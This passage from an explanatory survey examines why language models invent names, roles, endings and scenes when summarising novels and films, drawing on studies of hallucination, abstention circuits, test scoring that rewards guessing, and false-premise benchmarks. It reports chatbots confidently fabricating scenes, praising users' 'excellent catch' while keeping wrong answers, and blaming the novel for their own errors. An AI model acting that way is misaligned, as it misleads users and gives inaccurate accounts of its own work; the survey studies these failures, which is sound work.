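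The invented names in published summaries give this inference little support. Franklod Farnsworth and Joe Levenstein, from the summary of *The Man in the High Castle*, are not known defaults. Neither is Mervyn Hesketh, whom Laura marries in one of the false endings of *Carmilla*. His name also suits a nineteenth-century story with a narrator of English descent. But three names from two famous books are too few to settle the question.

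No published test seems to measure how often language models give false names for characters in plot summaries. The nearest evidence comes from factual writing. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled the false words and phrases in 157 biographies of real people written by an older version of ChatGPT. They found that 30.9% of proper nouns were false, but only 13.4% of people's names were, the lowest rate for any type of named thing. They suggest that this is because each prompt had already given ChatGPT the name of its subject. A request for a plot summary usually includes the author's name but none of the characters', so the rate for characters could be much higher.

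They also found that errors became more frequent over the course of a sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six. A sentence often begins with a person the reader already knows and ends with new information. If this also holds for fiction, the sentence "Threlkeld suspects the postmistress, Ada Crale" is more likely to be wrong about Ada Crale than about Threlkeld.

Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test by asking a model to summarise obscure novels from their titles alone, then to write original stories with the same settings and premises. If names in the summaries that don't appear in the novels often turned up in the original stories, the model would be filling gaps with names it usually uses. If they turned up in famous novels of the same genre instead, Chang and colleagues' explanation would be better.

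A default name can also be correct. Brzozowski and Chung cite a count of at least 62 books on Amazon featuring Elara Voss, a name that was apparently unknown before language models began using it. If the name appears in a summary of a recent self-published novel, the model may have made the character up, or she may be in the book because the novelist used a chatbot.

### The right people in the wrong roles

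In Coronado-Blázquez's title-only experiment, Llama 3.1 summarized Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The paper prints only Gemini 2.0's critique of the summary. All six characters whose roles the critique discusses are in the novel, but Llama got many of their relationships wrong.

In the novel, Linda gets lost while visiting a reservation in New Mexico and gives birth to John there. In Llama's summary, her family sends her back to London to give birth to Bernard. This swap gives Bernard John's role as her son and damages the rest of the plot, since John's birth outside the World State makes him an outsider in London.

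Llama also has Lenina marry Henry Foster. She sleeps with him in the novel, but the World State has abolished marriage, so she can't have taken the role of wife from another character in that society. By the test above, this is an altered relationship, not a role swap. Llama seems to have given the couple an outcome common for couples in fiction.

Bernard's fate is harder to classify. In the novel he goes into exile, but in the summary he returns to his conformist ways. Llama may have exchanged his fate with that of Henry Foster, who is conventional throughout, or it may equally have used a stock ending in which a rebel gives in. John is an outcast among the people of the reservation in the novel, but the summary makes him their leader. This new role is the reverse of his original one and doesn't match any other character's.

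The critique is wrong about Bernard's caste, because he is an Alpha-Plus in the novel, as the summary states. But its points about Linda, Lenina and Bernard's exile are right.

A model can make the same kind of mistake about a single minor character. *The Savage Detectives VI* also describes an exchange in which the blogger's wife asked ChatGPT about Heimito Künst, a character in the long middle part of Bolaño's novel. ChatGPT placed Künst's imprisonment in Latin America and described him as an artist or poet. She knew from the book that he was the guest the poet Ulises Lima brought to a friend's apartment in Israel, but ChatGPT resisted the correction. The novel is full of Latin American poets, so the model may have given Künst the life of a typical character in it. This is one conversation about a famous book, but models should be at least as likely to make such mistakes about minor characters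 in obscure novels.

Models also make mistakes about who was present at an event. In *TIMECHARA*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models play 14 characters from four famous series at particular points in the story. One question is whether the character saw Harry Potter receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas. A model playing Ron should say yes, because he was there, and one playing Hermione should say no. The benchmark has 10,895 questions, including some about events that haven't happened yet at the character's point in the story. The researchers report serious errors even from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

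Having the model work out separately when the event happened and whether the character was there reduced the errors, so at least some of the information was available to the model, which had failed to use it. Playing a role may have made the errors more likely, since agreeing that the character saw something keeps the conversation going. ChatGPT made the equivalent error in a plot summary of *The Savage Detectives* when it included García Madero in the visit to the old poet.

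### How a model loses track of who did what

Research on binding, or linking a fact to the right person or thing, offers a partial explanation. When a prompt says that the vicar owns a boat and the doctor owns a dog, the model has to track who owns what. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that it gives each pair an internal tag, called a binding ID, so "vicar" and "boat" share one tag and "doctor" and "dog" share another. To find what the doctor owns, the model looks for the thing with the doctor's tag. Swapping the positions of the internal states for "boat" and "dog" doesn't change which owner the model matches with each, which suggests that it relies on the tags rather than word order.

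*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) argues that one method isn't enough, especially as the number of pairs grows, and describes three. A model can use position, choosing the thing in the second pair because the doctor is in that pair. It can also use the word itself, finding the pair that contains "doctor". This second method doesn't work for "the dog belongs to the doctor", because the model processes "dog" before "doctor", so its internal state for "dog" can't include the owner. It can then use a pointer that leads from the dog back to the dog.

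Both papers study facts supplied in the prompt. A model summarizing a novel from its title alone has no text in which to tag Linda and John, so any link between them must come from its weights. Binding within the prompt may still help a wrong link survive. Once the summary says that Linda is Bernard's mother, that statement becomes part of the text the model is working from, and the model can treat them as mother and son for the rest of the plot. This makes the mistake look like a consistent part of the story.

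A model that learns a relation in one direction during training often can't state it in the other, a failure called the reversal curse. If its training text said only that "Linda's son is John", for example, it might fail to complete "John's mother is". *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that this happens because the model represents a person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer it is about to predict. These representations form in different layers of the network, and the model doesn't reliably connect them. By contrast, a human reader who learns in one place that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and in another that it was the centre of the French Revolution, attaches both facts to the same city.

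The reversal curse is probably not the main reason for Llama's mistake about Linda, because study guides to *Brave New World* describe her relationship with John in both directions many times. It should matter more for an obscure novel whose only review mentions a family relationship once. A similar problem could arise if a novel gives one character several names or titles, and one reviewer writes about Threlkeld while another writes about "the old botanist".

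A model might also get the characters' names right but their relationships wrong for a simpler reason. Almost every text about *Brave New World* mentions Bernard, Linda and John together, because Bernard brings the other two to London. The model therefore has plenty of evidence that the names belong together, but only some of those mentions identify Linda as John's mother. Ni and colleagues found that joint mentions helped models give correct facts, but a joint mention that doesn't specify the relationship could just as easily contribute to an error.

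Asking Llama "Who is Linda's son?" and "Who is John's mother?" separately would help distinguish these explanations. Two right answers would mean it had learned the relationship but got it wrong while writing the summary. One right answer would point to the reversal curse, and two wrong answers would suggest that the model knew the names but had never learned how the characters were related.

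## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

A model that can't recall the postmistress in an obscure novel could leave her out or say it doesn't know, instead of inventing her. Chatbots do sometimes say they don't know, so the question is why they don't do so every time they lack the knowledge.

Researchers have offered three explanations, and all of them could be true. A familiar name may switch off a model's tendency to decline to answer, the usual tests may reward guessing, and the later stages of training may make models overconfident. The evidence comes from short factual questions. Some are about films, songs and novelists, but none is about the plot of an obscure work.

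### Features that mark a name as known

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal differences in how a model processes names it has learned about and names it hasn't. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2, a 2024 family of small Google models, complete sentences about them. They counted a film as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

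The researchers then examined the model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder. The state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which this tool rewrites as a sum of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as the made-up title *20 Angry Men*. This held for the names of players, films, cities and songs.

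To find out whether these features affect what a model writes, the researchers strengthened them while asking the chat version of Gemma 2 about 100 unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smallest model decline almost every question. Removing that feature from the weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

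The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, normally fetch facts from the position of the name. Strengthening the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when it was well known.

This is good evidence that small models have an internal signal for familiarity. But Ferrando and colleagues discarded every name that fell between their two categories, which is where a half-known novel belongs. The signal also had little influence on what the model wrote about its own knowledge. When they asked the model whether it was sure it knew a particular film or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

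### A familiar author with an unfamiliar book

Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small 2024 model. When the model was given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue, it wrote "pickleball". When asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

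The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The chat format activates these features, so declining is the default. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them, which is why the model answers "basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the known-name features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

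The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact it is asked for. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, who is less famous. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-name features, though more weakly than Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

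A famous author's name could have the same effect on a question about a little-known book, for example if a user asked for the plot of the botanist novel and it were a forgotten early work by a celebrated crime writer.

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
2. The title is unfamiliar and does nothing to suppress them, but the author's name activates the known-name features.
3. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the reply begins with a summary instead of an apology.
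4. The model has learned nothing about this plot, so it continues with whatever is most likely given the author's other books and the genre.

This sequence is an inference from the Karpathy example, and no one seems to have tested it on novels. Isadora's experience fits it, since ChatGPT analysed a story that didn't exist after she attributed it to Jane Austen. But she had also told ChatGPT that the story was real, which could have been enough to prompt the analysis. A better test would give a model the same unfamiliar titles under famous and unknown authors' names and count how often it declined to answer in each case.

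The circuit also explains only part of why models answer. Activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and most of the experiments needed very strong interventions. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that recognition is separate from accuracy. In Arabic, the smallest Gemma 2 model places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and strengthening or weakening recognition works on this false fact just as it does on true ones.

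### When the signal to abstain comes too late

In Haiku, declining is the default and recognition overrides it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found almost the opposite in ten small open models. They looked at the moment before a model produces its first word and calculated

margin = score of the best token that begins an answer − score of the best token that begins an abstention

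A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time.

The margin was positive for an average of 27% of questions that had no answer, ranging from 11% for one version of Qwen 3.5 to 41% for one of Gemma 3. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models contained information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the parts of the model that promote abstention acted in later layers than those that promote answering, and were often too weak to reverse the result. Even when the researchers multiplied the strength of the abstention parts by 1,000, the models gave nearly as many unsupported answers as before.

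The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the questions were different. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and questions with a necessary document removed. None of these depends on an unfamiliar name. A question about the ending of an obscure novel is of another kind, because it has an answer that the model hasn't learned.

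### Errors that look like memories

Both explanations so far depend on something inside the model distinguishing what it has learned from what it hasn't. Cheang and colleagues show why this may not be enough. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state to tell wrong answers from right ones, separately for errors unconnected to the subject and for errors based on real associations, such as giving Obama's birthplace as Chicago.

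The study measured the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For LLaMA-3-8B, the classifiers scored 0.91 to 0.93 on errors unconnected to the subject, but only 0.58 to 0.69 on errors built on associations. The probability the model gave to its answer scored 0.49 on errors built on associations, so it did not help detect them.

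The researchers conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. When the model wrongly says Obama was born in Chicago, information flows from his name to the answer much as it does when the answer is right. When it makes up a birthplace for an unfamiliar person, its internal state resembles those for many other questions about unfamiliar people.

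If this holds for fiction, inventing a stock ending for an unknown thriller should leave detectable traces, but using the film's ending in a summary of the novel *The Shining* should not. A model is likely to make both kinds of error about a novel it half knows, sometimes in one summary. It may associate the novel with the author's usual detective, who isn't in this book, and have learned nothing that links the novel to its murderer.

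### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes the problem to how developers train and test models.

The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is true. In the simplest version of their result,

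error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The misjudgement rate is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify statements when half are true and half are false ones chosen at random. V is the number of true statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which should be small after pretraining.

Suppose a novel's postmistress could plausibly have any of 1,000 names and the model has learned nothing about her. The model can judge a proposed name no better than chance, so its misjudgement rate is 0.5. With one right name and 999 wrong ones, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/999, or about 99.9%, if δ is zero. For a murderer among five equally likely suspects, the minimum is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The minimum is therefore higher for a name with many plausible options than for a plot point with few.

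A related result is that when no pattern connects a set of facts, a base model (one that has only had pretraining) should get at least as large a share of them wrong as the share that appeared exactly once in its training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result comes from a statistical method that uses the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. It describes a whole class of facts and doesn't mean that a model will forget every detail that only one reviewer mentioned, but obscure fiction consists largely of such details.

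A model could avoid all these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text very badly, and pretraining penalises poor imitation.

Invented plots and characters survive later training because most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of correctly guessing the murderer in a story therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by saying it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

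| Scoring | Expected score for guessing | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a wrong answer | 0.2 × 1 = +0.2 | 0 |
| A wrong answer costs 3 points | 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a guess never scores worse than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k / (k + 1), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for false answers won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

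The incentive to score well on tests is real, but it can't be the whole explanation, because developers also train chatbots to decline, as Haiku's apology for Batkin shows. Plot summaries also have no single right answer, unlike exam questions. For these, the pressure to answer more likely comes from the people or programs that rate answers during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that if these raters reward length and confidence over accuracy, models will learn to produce detailed fabrications.

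A more serious objection is that penalizing wrong answers depends on the model assigning realistic probabilities to its answers. A penalty discourages guessing when the model assigns its answer a 20% chance of being right, but not when it assigns a false answer a 99% chance. With one point for a right answer and three lost for a wrong one, the expected score for that false answer is 0.99 − 0.01 × 3, or +0.96. Changing the scores would therefore help most with errors that the model can already distinguish from knowledge, while errors based on real associations would mostly remain.

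### Confidence after post-training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *The Alignment Paradox* that false answers with very high probabilities are common, and that post-training produces most of them. They asked 22,267 factual questions of five pairs of open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, each pair consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability (geometric mean) of the tokens in its answer, and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

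The base models each gave between 38 and 104 of these confident wrong answers, and the post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. Post-training also increased the number of confident right answers, but by a smaller factor. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the share that were wrong rose from 3–4% in the base models to 10–26% in the post-trained versions.

In one error, the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B named Ian Fleming as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, with 99.5% confidence. The author is John le Carré. Both men wrote British spy fiction, so the error resembles a genre default, although the book is famous. In a sample of 500 confident errors, the researchers attributed 44% to a close neighbour of the right answer in the same narrow field and another 32% to a more typical example.

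They also checked how close the models had come to the right answer. They took about 500 confident errors from each of two models, ranked all possible first tokens by probability, and found the rank of the token that begins the true answer. The rare facts came from PopQA, a set of questions about things that vary widely in popularity, and the common facts came from TriviaQA.

| Model and type of fact | Median rank of the true answer | In the top 5 | In the top 100 |
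|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, common | 6 | 46% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B, rare | 42 | 21% | 65% |
| Qwen-8B, common | 5 | 56% | 94% |
| Qwen-8B, rare | 16 | 28% | 81% |

When a model got a common fact wrong, the first token of the correct answer often ranked just below the wrong one, but for rare facts it usually ranked much lower. For about a third of Mistral's rare facts, it was not among the top 100 tokens. Even a high rank is weak evidence that the model knows the answer, because a token like "John" begins thousands of names besides "John le Carré" and could rank highly by luck. The murderer's name in a novel that hardly anyone has written about would probably rank lower still, and asking the model for a second or third guess would seldom recover it.

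When the researchers sampled ten new answers with some randomness, 68% of the confident errors came back as the same false name. These repeated errors would fall outside the *Nature* definition of confabulation, which covers only answers that vary.

Huang and colleagues counted confident errors at each training stage of Tülu 3, a public series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, to find where the confidence comes from. The count rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training it to imitate example answers, 621 after training on preferred answers, and 852 after training that rewards answers a program can verify.

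They have a mathematical explanation for the preference stage. A common method for it, called direct preference optimisation, minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × m)

Here m measures how far training has raised the preferred answer above the rejected one, β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches zero, so training always pushes the two answers further apart. A model that has learned nothing about the subject can still reduce the loss by becoming more certain.

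The researchers propose to stop rewarding the gap once it reaches a ceiling. Their model made 1,615 confident errors before training. Ordinary preference training, which has no ceiling, raised that to 1,630 after one pass through the training data and 2,409 after eight. With the ceiling, the count fell to 1,591 after one pass and 1,559 after eight. The missing ceiling was therefore a minor problem in this model unless training continued for unusually long.

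Some of the paper's figures also conflict. In one table, post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52.3% to 41.6%, but in another it raises accuracy on both sets of questions. The number of confident errors differs between tables too, although it rises steeply in all of them. The prompt asked for "only the entity name", which left little room to abstain. The study is better evidence that post-training makes wrong answers look certain than that it makes models answer more often.

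### Training that teaches abstention

Post-training can also encourage models to say they do not know. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes rewarding models for "I don't know" as well as for right answers. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This supports the incentive explanation fairly directly, because changing the reward changed how often the models were wrong. However, the main experiments used mathematics problems, and it is unclear whether the habit would carry over to questions about novels.

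Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions it had got wrong, and the results depended on the type of error. After training on errors unconnected to the subject, the model declined 82% of new questions of that type. It declined only 28% of the questions that had produced errors based on associations, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on association errors instead raised the refusal rate for that type only to 33%.

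For fiction, such training should work best on the most obscure works, where the model has no real associations to recall. It should work less well on half-known novels, and it could make a model decline to summarise some books it would have got right.

Telling a model to abstain when unsure has a similar drawback. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, an instruction to answer "I do not know" unless completely confident removed only 5.6% of the confident errors, and the model kept only 65% of its correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues had more success with a small program that reads the parts of a model involved in answering and abstaining. It chose correctly between the two 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did alone, and it reduced wrong abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The program needs access to a model's internal state, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

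### What published rates divide by

Figures for accuracy and abstention are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a model gets 100 questions about novels, answers 40 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. Its accuracy is 40% and its abstention rate is 30%, both out of all the questions. Its error rate could be any of three figures:

- 30% of all questions (30 / 100)
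- 43% of the questions it answered (30 / 70)
- 50% of the questions it failed to answer correctly (30 / 60)

The last figure shows how often the model gives a false answer when it doesn't give the right one. A model that answers 90 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and never abstains, scores 100% on this measure, even though only 10% of its answers are false.

The same care is necessary with the rates in the studies above.

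| Rate | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, Nguyen and colleagues | Unanswerable questions that the model was about to answer | All unanswerable questions |
| 2.5% to 9.3%, Huang and colleagues | Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence, after post-training | All questions |
| 10% to 26%, from the same counts | The same wrong answers | All answers with at least 95% confidence |
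| 82%, Cheang and colleagues | Refusals after training | Test questions that had produced errors unconnected to the subject |

None of these rates comes from tests on obscure fiction, and all come from fairly small open models. Larger models have the same weakness to some extent. Nguyen and colleagues cite broad evaluations in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably, and neither greater size nor longer reasoning consistently solved the problem.

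## How the question can add scenes that do not exist

A model that would have left a gap in a summary may fill it if a question implies that something belongs there. Nobody in the botanist novel writes a confession, so the question "What does the vicar write in his confession?" contains a false premise. If the model accepts the premise instead of correcting it, the answer will describe a confession that isn't in the book.

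People accidentally ask about scenes that do not exist when they misremember a book or confuse it with its film. A request for "every main event" contains no false claim, but it implies that the model can list them all. The evidence comes from famous films and novels and from factual questions, not from obscure fiction.

### Hitler in 1,000 films

In *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,000 of the top-rated films on IMDb. They first confirmed that the model recognised the film and asked the model for its favourite character and scene. Then they asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" In a follow-up, they stressed that they meant an explicit reference.

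Only 11.6% of the films mention Hitler, according to a search of their screenplays and subtitles. On average, the models confirmed such a scene in 41% of the films after the first question and in 53% by the end of the second. The table shows five of the models, and its last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Agreed after first question | Agreed by second | Agreed when the film mentions Hitler | Agreed when it doesn't |
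|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8% | 9% | 30% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 34% | 39% | 77% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 56% | 83% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 68% | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 59% | 77% | 96% | 75% |

An agreeing answer is sometimes correct, so the overall rates overstate the errors a little. A model that always agreed would be right for 11.6% of the films. When GPT-5 agreed, it was right only 15% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 4. Claude also failed to confirm 70% of the real references, so its low rate of false agreement comes partly from a general tendency not to confirm references. Even a correct "yes" could include an invented scene, because the grading checked only whether the model claimed that a reference existed.

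The invented scenes often suited the film. For the Bollywood film *Rockstar*, Grok 4 produced a line in Hindi about people who failed Hitler in painting. Hitler did fail the Vienna art academy's entrance exam twice, but nobody in the film mentions it.

Dutta and colleagues also asked five of the models about dinosaurs, which 4.5% of the films mention, and time machines, which 1.3% mention. By the second question, the models had agreed about dinosaurs for 46% of the films and time machines for 36%, compared with 47% for Hitler. Newer versions sometimes agreed more often than older ones. GPT-5 agreed about Hitler for more of the films than GPT-4o, which agreed for 55%.

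### False events that the models wrote themselves

It is hard to be sure that a film never mentions Hitler, so agreement in that test could be due to missing knowledge. Dutta and colleagues therefore designed HAUNT, a three-step test that uses events each model has already labelled as false. They ran it on the 1,000 films and on the 1,000 most downloaded novels from Project Gutenberg.

1. A model writes two events that happen in the work and two plausible ones that don't. Five models did this for every work, producing 20,000 statements about the films and 20,000 about the novels.
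2. Each model gets the statements without their labels and marks whether each event happens, with "I don't know" as an option.
3. A user tells the model that two scenes are their favourites. Both are false events that the same model wrote in the first step.

In the second step, the models gave 92% to 99% of their own statements about films the same label as in the first step, and 91% to 97% of those about novels. These figures leave out the "I don't know" answers. Nobody checked all the statements against the works, so some of the matching labels may be wrong.

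In the third step, DeepSeek agreed that 65% of its own false film scenes were real. Gemini accepted 59%, GPT-5 13%, Grok 4 11%, and Claude very few. Most of the false events a model accepted were ones it had already marked as false in the second step. For instance, Gemini had written that the student Rancho in *3 Idiots* accepts a scholarship abroad. When the user named this as a favourite scene, Gemini praised the "fantastic choice" and explained why the scene was so satisfying.

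With novels, DeepSeek and Gemini again agreed often, while Claude was even more resistant than it had been with films. The researchers suggest that this is because developers use Project Gutenberg heavily in training. If so, the result is a poor guide to novels missing from the training data.

GPT-5 accepted a Hitler reference in most films but few of its own false events, probably because a specific false event often conflicts with something the model has learned. If a user says that Andy Dufresne is recaptured in *The Shawshank Redemption*, the model can answer that he reaches Mexico. But no single fact about a film rules out a passing mention of Hitler. A model has learned few facts about an obscure novel, so it may accept even a very specific false premise about it.

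HAUNT acknowledges one weakness, which is that a "false" event written by a model may really happen in the work, so agreeing with it later would be a correction. But this probably doesn't explain most of the agreement by Gemini and DeepSeek, because they would have had to make the same mistake twice and get it right only when a user praised the scene.

### Corrections that are easy to miss

Newer models also leave some false premises unchallenged. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on false statements adapted from exam questions in five languages. In some prompts, a student or professor treated the statement as true and asked for reading on the subject. The models objected in 65% of their replies to these prompts.

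Many of these objections were unclear. In 29% of the replies to such requests, the model both affirmed the statement and objected to it, usually affirming it first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 60%. A study with 300 people suggested that such mixed replies may fail to correct a false belief.

HAUNT contains the same kind of reply about fiction. A user described an invented murder in the bunker in *Parasite*. DeepSeek called it a "fascinating interpretation", then explained that the murder doesn't occur, and ended by praising the user's "brilliant observation". HAUNT's grading would count this as a rejection, but somebody reading quickly could think the scene is real.

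### How one invention supports the next

An invention in one of a chatbot's replies can lead to more in the next, just as one wrong detail makes others more likely within a summary. Suppose its summary of the botanist novel includes a housekeeper, Mrs Pell, who isn't in the book. The user then asks, "Why does Mrs Pell lie to the botanist?" The name is now in both the summary and the question, which also adds a lie. When the text is about a housekeeper who lies to a detective, a guilty secret is a likely continuation. The model has no new information about the novel, but it has more text that supports the invention. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes this as a strengthened association, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer makes related false output more likely.

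The classic experiment on this, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now outdated, on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time and then justified the answer. When asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that Hale had attended Bowdoin.

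When shown their false justifications in separate conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 87%. The models had therefore produced these errors to fit an answer they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge. A question such as "Is there a scene where the vicar confesses?" can lead to the same mistake, because a model that starts with "yes" then has to describe the scene.

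*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar pattern in long factual answers by newer open models. It checked whether a claim was more likely to be unsupported when it followed another unsupported claim.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Ratio | Unsupported after an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (0.6 billion weights) | 74% | 1.08 | about 80% |
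| Largest in this comparison (8 billion) | 29% | 1.71 | about 50% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims in both situations, so Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. However, an earlier error had a greater relative effect on the larger model. Some of this effect may come from difficult topics, on which a model makes several mistakes for the same reason. The effect persisted when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

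His results also suggest why asking for more detail is risky. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end. A request for "every main event" produces a longer answer, so more of its claims come late, where they are less reliable. Also, if the model has learned only four events from a novel and the user wants ten, it must stop early or invent the other six.

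### A conversation about *The Savage Detectives*

In the University of British Columbia blog post *The Savage Detectives VI*, a blogger who teaches the book found that ChatGPT gave a reasonable overview but made more mistakes as he asked for more detail. For example, it placed the poet Ulises Lima's last appearance in Europe instead of Mexico City. After he objected, ChatGPT presented its wrong answer as merely vague, conceding that the last sightings were "more precise (and more interesting)" than it had suggested.

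ChatGPT also attributed the vagueness of its answer to the novel. It described Arturo Belano's travels in Africa as "often read as Liberia or Angola, though the novel is oblique", but the novel is explicit that he goes to both countries. ChatGPT later claimed that Lima vanishes from the record more completely than anyone else in the book, although it had already said much the same of García Madero, for whom the claim is better supported.

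The blogger's wife had a similar experience when she questioned ChatGPT's false biography of Heimito Künst. It complimented her on an "excellent catch" and told her that many careful readers had wondered the same thing, but kept getting the character wrong. Eventually it attributed its errors to the novel's many narrators, whose testimonies are easy to blur together. That could plausibly explain a human reader's confusion, but nothing in the conversation shows that it caused ChatGPT's errors.

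These exchanges suggest that chatbots don't always simply agree with users. ChatGPT's tone was agreeable, but its facts stayed close to what it had already written. Both users were right, so deferring to them would have improved the answers. But a chatbot's earlier replies influence its next answer along with the user's correction, and here the correction was one short objection after paragraphs of confidently stated errors.

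### Titles that do not exist

A made-up title is the most extreme false premise because everything the model says about the work's contents is wrong, which makes the answers easy to grade. *HalluLens* (2025) uses the term "false acceptance rate" for the share of made-up names that a model treats as real.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones and discarding any that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Most are medical terms or events, but 441 come from the names of creative works and places, such as "Rock The Great Crime". Six open models answered questions about all of the names. They treated a name as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33% when asked what it meant.

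For the names based on creative works and places, models described the thing as real in an average of 18% of cases when asked whether it existed, 24% when asked when it appeared, 29% when asked what it was and 35% when asked where it was set or located. Models differed widely when asked what the thing was, with Qwen 3 8B describing it as real in 3% of cases and Gemma 3 12B in 94%. Asking whether a book exists before asking about its plot should therefore help with some models, but Gemma 3 still said 56% of these names were real when asked directly whether they existed.

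Some models that accept false premises also show very little caution on other questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small model designed to run on users' devices invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises and declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming tasks and found that those that fabricated most on impossible requests also tended to do so on ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.64. A model's inventions in response to trick questions may therefore reflect a general tendency to fabricate.

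Accepting a fake title is a different error from misdescribing a real book. A model that declined every question about fake titles would get a perfect score, because declining is always right. If a novel is real but obscure, the model may have learned its premise, and the best answer would give the premise and admit to not knowing the rest. Only questions about real books can test whether a model changes endings or swaps characters' roles. A fake title can also sound odd enough to be recognizable as fake. People who rated a sample of the made-up names for events, works and places found them much less specific than rare real ones.

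Jung and Gonen found that, across combinations of models and questions, the rate of abstention on made-up names correlated more strongly with the rate on rare real names (0.755) than with the rate on common ones (0.322). Fake titles are therefore a reasonable test of whether a model will try to describe an obscure book, but not of how accurate the description will be.

### Deference or missing knowledge

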